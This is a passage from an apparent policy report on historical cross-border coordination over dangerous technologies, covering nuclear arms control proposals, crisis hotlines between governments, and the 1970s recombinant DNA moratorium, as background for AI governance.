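Germany surrendered in May 1945, which removed the original reason for building the bomb. In June, a committee of seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, wrote a report on what should happen next.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that the American monopoly could not last. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the bombing of Hiroshima.

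If Washington hoped for an international agreement, they wrote, it should not use the bomb on Japan without warning, because nobody would then trust it to help abolish such weapons. It should instead demonstrate the bomb to Allied representatives in a desert or on a barren island. If Washington thought an agreement was impossible, it should keep the bomb secret longer and build up its lead before the race began. They admitted that continued secrecy might make other countries more suspicious.

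They also considered how to police an agreement, since "no paper agreement can be sufficient". Inspectors could ration uranium ore so that no country had enough for a bomb, but this would also keep all countries from producing nuclear power. Alternatively, countries could mine as much as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Nine days later the Interim Committee, which advised the president on the bomb, reaffirmed that the United States should use it. The committee's panel of four scientists, which included Oppenheimer, had advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. According to the CERN Courier, the scientists who had become prominent government advisers favoured immediate military use, contrary to the Franck Report.

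The same panel did recommend that the government speak to its allies before using the bomb, and the committee agreed. This was close to what Bohr had wanted, but President Harry Truman did little of it at the Potsdam conference in July. He walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter, to keep the conversation casual, and mentioned a powerful new weapon. Neither man mentioned controlling it, and according to Truman, Stalin wished him luck with it.

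Meanwhile, Szilard and 69 colleagues had signed a petition dated 17 July, the day after the first test explosion. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless he had published the detailed terms he would impose and Japan had refused to surrender. Even then, Szilard wanted him to weigh the moral responsibilities first.

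General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, saw the petition as a threat to secrecy. Groves (1945), in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, had written to Cherwell on 4 July to ask about a meeting with Szilard. According to the Nuclear Museum, the petition went from Szilard to the physicist Arthur Compton, then to Groves's deputy and to Groves, who did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, so neither Stimson nor Truman saw it. Unlike Einstein's letter, the petition had to pass through people who wanted it to fail, and it failed at the first of the six steps.

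### Why the United Nations could not agree

According to the history blog Nuclear Secrecy, Bohr influenced Los Alamos scientists such as Oppenheimer much more than he influenced heads of government. In January 1946 Oppenheimer joined a panel that helped the diplomat Dean Acheson draft an American policy on nuclear control. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the panel.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the authority would own all the material that could be used to make a bomb. It would also run the dangerous plants itself. The report argued that inspecting nationally run plants would not be enough, because a country could run a legal plant while secretly preparing to use it for weapons. If only the authority could enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant would be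 a violation, and inspectors would not have to determine its purpose. Bohr was still disappointed, because he thought the report did not make openness central enough.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, and a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that he wanted a simple majority to decide. Such a penalty can sustain an agreement only if each side expects to be judged fairly. Most UN members were friendlier to Washington than to Moscow, so Stalin could expect the majority to favor the United States.

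The two governments also disagreed about who should act first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs only after the authority could ensure that nobody else was able to build one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The Soviet Union would have to open its territory while the Americans were still armed. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that every country ban the bomb first and that governments discuss verification only afterward. The United States would have had to disarm before governments had agreed on how to check that others had complied.

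Neither side compromised much. In October a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. American officials never considered concessions on the main structure of the plan. Time's *The Inflexibles* describes Britain, Canada and the Netherlands as unhappy with this rigidity, and only Australia and Brazil as still backing Baruch's demand for an immediate decision.

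The UN's atomic energy commission nevertheless approved the plan by ten votes to none on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Some histories date the vote to 31 December, but the newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* gives 30 December. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes of control can attract broad support. In this case the support counted for little, because the Soviet Union, whose agreement mattered most, had abstained and held a veto in the Security Council.

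Soviet documents make the Baruch Plan's failure look close to inevitable. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained that his country seemed to oppose any kind of verification. Molotov then suggested offering permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. But Stalin continued the crash programme to build the bomb that he had started in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

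### Would an early approach have worked?

Bohr had predicted the failure in 1946, so it does not refute him. He had warned that an offer from a country with a long lead would look like coercion, and by the time Baruch spoke, the United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. Whether Bohr was right depends on whether Stalin would have behaved differently if Roosevelt had approached him in 1944.

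Roosevelt and Churchill refused mainly to preserve secrecy, which Soviet spies had already breached. The spies had obtained British findings about the bomb in 1941, and Stalin approved a small uranium project the following year. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who reached Los Alamos in August 1944, passed a detailed description of the plutonium bomb to Moscow in 1945. Stalin would have learned very little from a general statement that the project existed.

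Because Stalin already knew about the bomb, Bohr's plan to tell him looks less risky than it seemed to Churchill. The news would not have surprised Stalin, but Roosevelt could have shown that he was willing to share a secret with him. By saying nothing, Roosevelt showed Stalin that his allies did not trust him.

One real risk of telling Stalin about the bomb was that an official message from Roosevelt could have convinced him it was real and led him to begin the Soviet crash programme a year earlier. The Soviet project remained small until August 1945, partly because Stalin and his secret police chief, Lavrentii Beria, did not fully trust what their spies and scientists told them.

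The other obstacle was the openness Bohr wanted in return. He thought security required opening "every major technical enterprise, industrial as well as military" to international control, and Stalin ran one of the most closed countries in the world. Oppenheimer admired Bohr and regretted that nobody had tried his approach, but he knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope".

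Soviet intelligence used Bohr's scientific friendships in a way he had not intended. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had invited him to Russia in 1944. In November 1945, a physicist working for Soviet intelligence visited Bohr in Copenhagen with a letter of introduction from Kapitsa and a list of technical questions. The Cold War International History Project (1994) published Beria's report to Stalin on the visit. The answers in the report stayed close to what the American government had already published, although a former Soviet intelligence officer had claimed that Bohr gave away secrets.

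Early talks would probably not have prevented a Soviet bomb. They might have reduced suspicion a little, or shown Roosevelt sooner that Stalin would not accept inspection, which would also have been useful. Stalin never received the offer, so nobody can say more with confidence.

### From private memoranda to public appeals

In 1948 Bohr tried once more in private, urging the American secretary of state, George Marshall, to offer the world mutual openness, but Marshall did not do so. In June 1950 Bohr gave up on private appeals and published an open letter to the United Nations.

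Bohr quoted his wartime memoranda, so readers could learn for the first time what he had told Roosevelt. Diplomats had expected openness to follow from an agreement on weapons, but Bohr now thought governments needed openness first to trust each other enough to agree. The countries that had pioneered atomic energy could begin by offering it, since they had the most valuable information to share. Any government that refused would be making "a confession of lack of confidence in the strength of their own cause".

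That argument depended on people in the refusing country hearing about the offer. *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"* (Suvorov, 1985) introduced the letter's first publication in Russian, 35 years after Bohr published it, and dismissed his idea of an open world as unrealisable. The Korean War began about two weeks after Bohr published the letter, and no government took up his proposal.

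Hydrogen bombs, far more powerful than the bombs of 1945, gave scientists a new reason to speak out. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing crew with radioactive ash. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell drafted a statement, which Einstein signed a few days before he died. Russell released it in London on 9 July 1955 as the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, with eleven signatories, nine of them Nobel laureates. He made sure they included the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was a communist, and Leopold Infeld, a scientist from Soviet-bloc Poland.

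The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 asked governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes, and to settle their disputes peacefully. Its signatories did not rely on a ban, because they expected both sides to make hydrogen bombs again as soon as a war broke out. Russell sent the text to the leaders of six countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China. The American, Soviet, British and French leaders met in Geneva nine days after he released it, but they had already arranged the summit.

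The manifesto had a more lasting effect on scientists. Its signatories had called for a conference, and in July 1957 the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 scientists to meet in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Three came from the Soviet Union, including Skobeltsyn, who had written to Molotov in 1946, and one came from China. The Pugwash conferences became a regular unofficial dialogue. Soviet scientists could hardly have attended without official permission, so Western participants could not be sure when they were hearing a private opinion, but their own views had a good chance of reaching Moscow.

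The chemist Linus Pauling, another signatory of the manifesto, organized a petition for an immediate international agreement to stop nuclear tests. In January 1958 he gave it to the UN secretary-general with the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists. The scientists warned that fallout, the radioactive dust from explosions, was harming people's health and would damage later generations. They also saw a test ban as a first step towards disarmament, to be taken before more countries had the bomb. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of those who had helped to collect the signatures, but Pauling refused to give them.

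### Who can take credit for the test ban?

The Soviet Union suspended its tests in March 1958, two months after Pauling delivered his petition, and the United States and Britain suspended theirs that autumn. India's prime minister had asked for a halt in 1954 and the Soviet government had proposed one in 1955, so the petition may not have prompted the suspensions, despite the timing. The moratorium lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

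Negotiators for a permanent test ban disagreed mainly about underground tests, which seismologists could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected them of wanting to spy. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", in each other's countries to reduce the need for inspections.

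In December, Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy offering to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The letter is the best documentary evidence of Pugwash's influence, since it included a proposal scientists had made about three months earlier. But the Americans wanted at least seven inspections, and the negotiators never agreed on a number.

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside its rivals' borders. The treaty allowed underground tests to continue, so it required neither black boxes nor inspectors. The documents show that Pugwash scientists helped with a broader ban that governments failed to agree on, but do not show that they helped produce the 1963 treaty.

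Participants and admirers have given scientists more credit for the treaty. The Pugwash organisation says it laid the groundwork for the treaty, among other agreements. The chairman of the Norwegian Nobel Committee doubted that governments would have reached it by then without scientists' persistent warnings, though he did not call it Pauling's work. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that in 1962 he had urged a minister to revive the idea of a ban that left out underground tests. He may have helped to persuade Khrushchev, but President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed a similar limit in 1959.

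The claim about public pressure is plausible because the treaty dealt with the danger that had alarmed the public, ending most fallout from tests by the first three countries to sign it. Pauling had also wanted to end the development of new weapons, but the treaty did not do that, and both superpowers kept testing underground for decades. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given Kennedy and Khrushchev their own strong reason to want an agreement.

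### Szilard proposes a direct line

Szilard had wanted to address a Soviet leader since the 1940s. American law forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments without permission, and he could not get permission to write to Stalin, so he published his letter as an article, *To Stalin*. In it, he explained how Stalin could take the initiative in ending the deadlock.

In October 1960 Szilard managed to meet Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, who was in New York for the UN General Assembly. Khrushchev had set aside fifteen minutes, but by Szilard's account they talked for about two hours. Szilard proposed a direct telephone line between Moscow and Washington for emergencies, and Khrushchev liked the idea.

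In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, using teleprinters instead of telephones. Szilard's contribution is hard to judge, because the editor of the American magazine *Parade* had published the same suggestion earlier in 1960, and both leaders had learned during the missile crisis how long an urgent message could take. Szilard did put the idea to Khrushchev in person and received a favourable answer. He was asking for much less than Bohr had, since the governments could install a line without giving up weapons or admitting inspectors.

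## How have direct lines between governments been used?

Kennedy and Khrushchev had no quick private way to reach each other during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On 26 October Khrushchev sent a long letter hinting at a settlement. It took nearly 12 hours to reach Washington in full from the American embassy in Moscow, because staff had to translate it, encode it and send it in sections. The next morning, while Kennedy's advisers were still working on an answer, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter with tougher terms. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later recalled handing his coded cables to a telegraph company's messenger, who came by bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw his missiles, he had the message read out on the radio to save time.

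The two governments had already discussed a direct line of the kind Szilard proposed. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, report that the United States formally proposed one in April 1962, but that negotiations stalled until the crisis showed why the line was needed.

### A teletype link

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on 20 June 1963 to set up a direct communications link. According to the text in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), the link was for use "in time of emergency", a phrase the memorandum did not define. Each government promised to keep its end working and to deliver any message promptly to its leader. Each would write in its own language and leave translation to the recipient, so the Americans gave Moscow four sets of English teleprinters and received four Russian sets. The embassies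 delivered the tapes that held the encryption keys.

Simon and Simon explain that the negotiators preferred text to a telephone because a hasty decision, an outburst of temper or a bad translation during a call could increase the danger. Text also gave leaders time to think and a record to check.

The line opened on 30 August 1963, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines*. The American terminal was in the Pentagon's military command centre. Electrospaces (2012), a website about communications equipment, describes six teams of two who work eight-hour shifts there, each led by an officer who serves as presidential translator. The command centre tests the line routinely. When a real message arrives, the team locks the doors and answers directly to the president. The team can pass messages to the president but has no power to negotiate.

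The governments wanted to keep real messages rare. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* mentions a concern that using the link for "other matters" would make it less effective. The tests kept the staff and machines ready without reducing the attention a real message would get.

### Twenty messages in six days

For almost four years the line carried only tests and New Year greetings. On 5 June 1967, hours after Israel attacked Egypt at the start of the Six-Day War, the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, sent the first substantive message. According to The Liberty Incident, a website about the war, the message left Moscow at 7.47 a.m. Washington time and reached the Pentagon at 7.59. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, discovered that the terminal was in his building and had the line extended to the White House. According to the notes on *Message From President Johnson to Premier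 Kosygin* (Johnson, 1967), President Lyndon Johnson's reply left at 8.57 and arrived two minutes later.

American operators asked their Moscow colleagues how to address Kosygin, and on their advice Johnson's reply began "Comrade Kosygin". Dobrynin later said that the Russians had wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recounted this in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

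The two leaders had exchanged 20 messages by 10 June, counting a telegram between their foreign ministers that the Americans sent again over the line. The Soviet messages averaged 99 words and the American ones 167. The messages served at least three purposes.

The first was bargaining, for which the line worked badly. On 6 June Johnson asked Kosygin to support a ceasefire with a prompt withdrawal of troops, which was roughly what Moscow wanted. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. Meanwhile, his ambassador at the United Nations accepted a ceasefire that did not mention withdrawal, which the Americans were happy to take. Thompson thought they would probably have agreed to the version with withdrawal. The leaders could reach each other in minutes, but Simon and Simon found that communication between Moscow and its diplomats in New York was so slow that a deputy foreign minister ended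 up telephoning them on an open line.

The line was more useful for preventing a misunderstanding. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, off Egypt. Johnson told Kosygin that American aircraft were on their way to help the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not think they were joining the war. Kosygin passed the news to Egypt and told Johnson that he had. Thompson said that this made "a big impression on the Russians". The Soviets could believe the message because their ships in the area could see where the aircraft went.

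Two days later, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the same line to warn that unless they stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take action, "including military." Thompson checked the Russian text himself to confirm that it included those words. Some of those present feared that too polite a reply would look like backing down. Johnson sent a calm answer about 40 minutes later, while his navy moved closer to Syria. The two sides exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and the danger receded as Israel stopped fighting.

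Johnson later said that the line had helped to "alleviate the situation". Simon and Simon only partly agree. They point out that the line went unused in the three weeks before the war, when a message might have done the most good, and that Kosygin's threat raised the tension that later messages had to reduce. They credit the outcome more to level-headed American officials than to the equipment. But the written text did let those officials study the threat before answering it.

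### 1971, 1973 and 1979

Leaders next used the line in a crisis four years later, in December 1971, when India, a Soviet ally, was winning a war against Pakistan, which Washington supported. President Richard Nixon sent a message at 11.30 a.m. on Sunday 12 December, according to an extract in Time from the memoirs of his adviser Henry Kissinger. In *Message From President Nixon to Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev*, Nixon (1971) complained that India's assurances were vague and warned that time was "of the essence". The reply arrived at 5 a.m. on Monday, more than 17 hours later, and said only that Moscow was clarifying the circumstances in India and would report back.

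Nixon already had confidential contacts with Moscow and proposed in the same message to keep using them, so he seems to have chosen the hotline to show how serious he was. He also wanted others to know about the exchange, since five days later his government described it to China in the State Department's *Message From the Government of the United States* (1971). Kissinger credited pressure of this kind with stopping India from attacking West Pakistan, but most other accounts criticize how Nixon's administration handled the crisis.

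In October 1973 Egypt and Syria were at war with Israel, and the United States and the Soviet Union had arranged a ceasefire that did not hold. In a hotline message that arrived at 12.36 p.m. on 23 October, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, accused Israel of "treachery" and asked Washington to help make it stop (Brezhnev, 1973, *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*). Nixon answered 34 minutes later that, as he understood it, Egypt had broken the ceasefire.

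The most dangerous message of that war came through Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, rather than over the hotline. On the night of 24 October, Brezhnev proposed that the two countries send troops to Egypt together, and wrote that otherwise he might have to consider acting alone. The United States put its forces around the world on higher alert and sent Nixon's reply to the Soviet embassy at 5.40 the next morning. The leaders used the hotline again on 26 and 27 October to discuss food and blood supplies for a trapped Egyptian army. The hotline was slow for long messages. According to the State Department's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973*, Kissinger remembered Brezhnev's message of 26 October starting to arrive shortly after 9 p.m., but the White House did not log it until 11.35 p.m.

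After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the line to call for their withdrawal. He described the invasion as "a clear threat to the peace" (text reproduced by Alpha History). In the CPSU Politburo's *Reply to an appeal of President Carter about the issue of Afghanistan* (1979), approved on 29 December, Brezhnev wrote that it was "impossible to agree in any way" with Carter's assessment. UPI (1979) reported both messages that day, so the exchange was not confidential. Moscow understood Carter's message but wanted to be in Afghanistan anyway, and its troops stayed for nine years.

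Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which either side used the line during the Cold War. When they wrote, only the messages from 1967 were readily available to researchers, so nobody outside government could say how often the line had worked.

The two governments kept improving the line. The original cable was vulnerable (a Finnish farmer once ploughed through it), and in 1971 they agreed to add satellite circuits. In 1984 they agreed to add fax machines, which could send maps and were much faster than teleprinters, according to the State Department (1984). Email followed in 2008, but none of these upgrades added voice calls.

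### Ships, missiles and a shared watch room

Other channels dealt with incidents that happened every week. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and their crews sometimes aimed guns at each other or tried to force the other ship to turn. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 required US and Soviet captains to keep clear of ships carrying out difficult manoeuvres, use agreed signals and refrain from simulating attacks. Each navy reported complaints through the other's naval attaché, and officers from both navies met every year to review them. The agreement did not limit the number or type of ships, so neither side lost anything by keeping it. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when Washington cut many other contacts.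 Dangerous encounters became less common, though the navies still shadowed each other and some collisions occurred.

In September 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which made this kind of exchange routine. The American centre is in the State Department, and the Soviet one was in the defence ministry. Duty officers staff the centres day and night and send notices in a fixed format. They must, for example, give at least 24 hours' notice before the test launch of a long-range missile. The treaties specify which events require a notice, so an officer does not need a minister's permission to send one. The centres exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the New START arms treaty alone before Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

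Russia also used this channel in November 2024, when it fired a new type of missile at Ukraine. The Kremlin said it had warned Washington about 30 minutes earlier, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had received notice. No treaty required a warning for a missile of that range. Relations between the two governments were very poor at the time, but both had an interest in making sure nobody mistook the launch for a nuclear attack.

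A notice still has to reach the right people. In January 1995 Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket, but the information never got to the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile. President Boris Yeltsin's aides then brought him the case from which he could order a nuclear strike. The failure occurred within the Russian government, just as part of the delay over the Medicare breach occurred within the Australian government.

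The United States and Russia ran a temporary joint centre at an air force base in Colorado for a few weeks around New Year 2000. Many older computers stored years as two digits, and both governments worried that their missile-warning systems might fail or raise a false alarm when "99" became "00". At the centre, about 20 Russian officers sat with American officers and could watch American warning data and telephone Moscow. Russia had stopped cooperating on the problem in the spring of 1999 because NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, but it resumed cooperation in time.

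The computers caused no serious trouble. American sensors detected short-range missiles that Russian forces fired in the war in Chechnya, but nobody took them for an attack on the United States. In June 2000 the two presidents agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but disputes over matters such as liability and taxes delayed it, and it never opened. It had no fixed deadline, unlike the temporary centre, which also dealt with a fault that embarrassed neither side.

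### Cyber lines and the 2015 promise

In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on three channels for cyber incidents. Technical teams would exchange information about malicious software, the risk reduction centres would relay questions about suspicious activity, and a White House official would have a direct telephone line to a senior member of Russia's Security Council. Months later, Russia's seizure of Crimea ended most of the wider cooperation on cyber security, but the channels remained.

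On 31 October 2016, the Obama administration sent Russia a message through the risk reduction centres about Russian interference in the American election. Obama had already warned Putin about it in person. Officials later told reporters that the message called the interference unacceptable and said that international law applied in cyberspace. They described the Russian reply as noncommittal.

American officials saw no major attack on voting systems on election day. The warning may have helped, or Russia may never have planned such an attack. The leaked emails that had done most of the damage were already public. The channel was designed to stop one side from misreading an accident, but here the United States used it to tell Russia to stop doing something deliberate.

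The United States complained that China was stealing commercial secrets. In September 2015 Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal companies' secrets by hacking to benefit its own firms, or knowingly support such theft. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. They also agreed to hold regular talks between ministers and to set up a hotline for cases that officials could not settle.

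The best evidence that hacking fell comes from the American security firm FireEye. In 2016 it reported that break-ins it could attribute to groups in China had dropped from more than 60 in one month of early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But most of the decline happened before the two presidents met. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and to American pressure, which included criminal charges against five Chinese officers in 2014. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect. By late 2018, during a trade war, American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The agreement, backed by the threat of sanctions, probably helped for a year or two, but the hotline had little to do with that.

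### Unanswered calls to Beijing

China and the United States have had a telephone link between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes how rarely Beijing has answered in a crisis. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take Bill Clinton's call.

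On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people aboard. The foreign ministry in Beijing took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador's call. China held the crew for 11 days, until the US government wrote that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission.

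In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims. The American defence secretary and top general failed to reach their Chinese counterparts, and China suspended several sets of military talks. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. China refused the defence secretary's call on the line between the two defence ministries, and its ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere". The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic* describes telephones ringing in empty rooms for hours.

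The defence link did work in the autumn of 2020, when Chinese leaders feared that President Trump might start a military crisis before the American election. Unofficial contacts told the Pentagon about this fear. General Mark Milley then used the link to assure his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming, and China took the call because it thought it might be the target.

Freeman and McFarland offer several explanations for the silences. Chinese officials compare crisis lines to seatbelts for speeding drivers, saying the lines make it safer for the Americans to sail and fly close to China. Chinese strategists also see some advantage in keeping a rival uncertain. And a junior officer who talks to foreigners without instructions risks being accused of disloyalty, so nobody answers until the top leaders have agreed on a position, which can take days.

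The seatbelt argument is partly persuasive. American and Soviet ships shadowed each other across the oceans, so both navies gained from safer encounters. American aircraft patrol near China far more often than Chinese aircraft patrol near the United States, so rules that make patrols safer help Washington more. But the Chinese pilot who died in 2001 would have benefited from such rules too, and a crisis over Taiwan would endanger China at least as much as the United States.

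China is willing to negotiate about crisis lines, often after a crisis has passed. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, China announced that the two governments would speed up work on a memorandum on crisis communication. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* names the heads of the delegations as Cynthia Karras, who covers China policy at the Pentagon, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei of the Chinese military's office for international cooperation. They discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information quickly, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement.

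The Chinese defence ministry counted this as the working group's fourth meeting, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), though some reports call it the first. A group of the same name had met in October 2020, as the South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention* reported at the time. The meeting was therefore the first since the summit, but it followed six years of intermittent talks. In early December The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described the memorandum as unfinished and progress as slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

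### Why do some lines stay silent?

| Channel | What prompts a message | Who receives it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline (1963) | An undefined "emergency" | Duty translators, who take it to the leader | 11 known Cold War episodes |
| Incidents at Sea (1972) | A dangerous encounter between ships or aircraft | Naval attachés, then a yearly meeting | Regular use, even in bad years |
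| Risk reduction centres (1987) | Events that treaties list | Duty officers, day and night | Many thousands of notices |
| US–Russia cyber link (2013) | A suspicious cyber incident | The same duty officers | One well-known warning, in 2016 |
| US–China defence link (2008) | Nothing that both sides accept as binding | Officials who wait for instructions | Answered in 2020, refused in 2023 |

An agreed trigger helps most when the message is routine. Officers at the risk reduction centres send a notice of a launch because launches are on the agreed list of events to report. The Americans believed that the defence link existed for cases like the balloon, but China did not feel obliged to answer. Leaders can use a direct line without a precise trigger, as Johnson and Kosygin did, if both think the situation is dangerous.

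The person who answers may need very little authority to be useful. The hotline's translators can only deliver a message, but that is enough if the leader will read it. Freeman and McFarland suggest a text link for China that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without replying to it, an idea they take from the risk analyst Christian Ruhl. A junior officer could then confirm that Beijing had the message while its leaders were still deciding what to say.

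Routine messages show each side that the equipment works and give the staff practice. They also make silence informative, because a missed hourly test is a fault that someone must explain, whereas an unanswered call on an unused line could have many causes. In their proposal, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw a similar lesson from the two countries' maritime safety talks, which began in 1998. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

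The hardest condition to meet is keeping a channel open during unrelated disputes. Beijing can punish Washington by suspending military talks and lose little itself, since Washington usually wants the talks more. Moscow had less reason to suspend the Incidents at Sea agreement, because doing so would have put its own ships in more danger. A clause forbidding suspension would not change these incentives, but a channel that regularly gives both sides something they need might.

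All four conditions may partly result from something else. Washington and Moscow built good channels after a crisis that frightened both, so the same fear could explain both the channels and their use. Some experts conclude that China will need a scare of its own first. Freeman and McFarland think waiting for one is too dangerous. They would keep negotiating but rely more on contacts that Beijing is less likely to cut, such as discreet meetings between named officials and unofficial talks between retired generals.

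## When have scientists and companies coordinated across borders?

The 2023 pause letter argued that society had "hit pause on other technologies" before, giving changes to the human germline as one example. Scientists, manufacturers and power companies have agreed on limits across borders, sometimes before any government required it. Four cases show what made these agreements possible and how far the same conditions hold for AI.

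### Gene splicing

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably. A colleague objected, and Berg dropped that part of his plan. Two years later other researchers worked out how to splice foreign genes into bacteria and copy them there, and laboratories began asking for the materials. Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of these laboratories wanted to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up.

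In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and asked for an international meeting and for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Several signatories were leaders in gene splicing, so they were postponing work of their own.

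A fairly small community of molecular biologists had to agree on how to handle recombinant DNA research. The organisers invited about 150 participants, some 60 of them from outside the United States, to the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that participants agreed most of the work should go ahead if containment matched the estimated risk. The lowest of four containment levels required staff to wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench, while the highest required airlocks, showers and filtered air. Participants also wanted scientists to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and to share improved strains freely. A few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, remained off limits.

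The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. For some experiments it required strains of *E. coli* so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The first version applied only to NIH-supported research (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but the NIH paid for most American work of this kind and could withdraw the money. Other federal agencies adopted the rules, and Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow them, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

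Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* finds no known breach of the voluntary pause, though nobody was inspecting laboratories. It counts two known breaches of the later guidelines. In early 1977 researchers in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier that the NIH had provisionally approved but not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier. The university announced the success in May without mentioning the breach, which a reporter for *Science* exposed in September. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, put spliced DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

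The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had caused no harm. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists followed the rules because they were first worried about the danger and later afraid that a breach would lose them public trust. He also thinks heavier or less flexible rules would have led to more breaches, because the rewards for cloning genes were growing.

### The ozone layer

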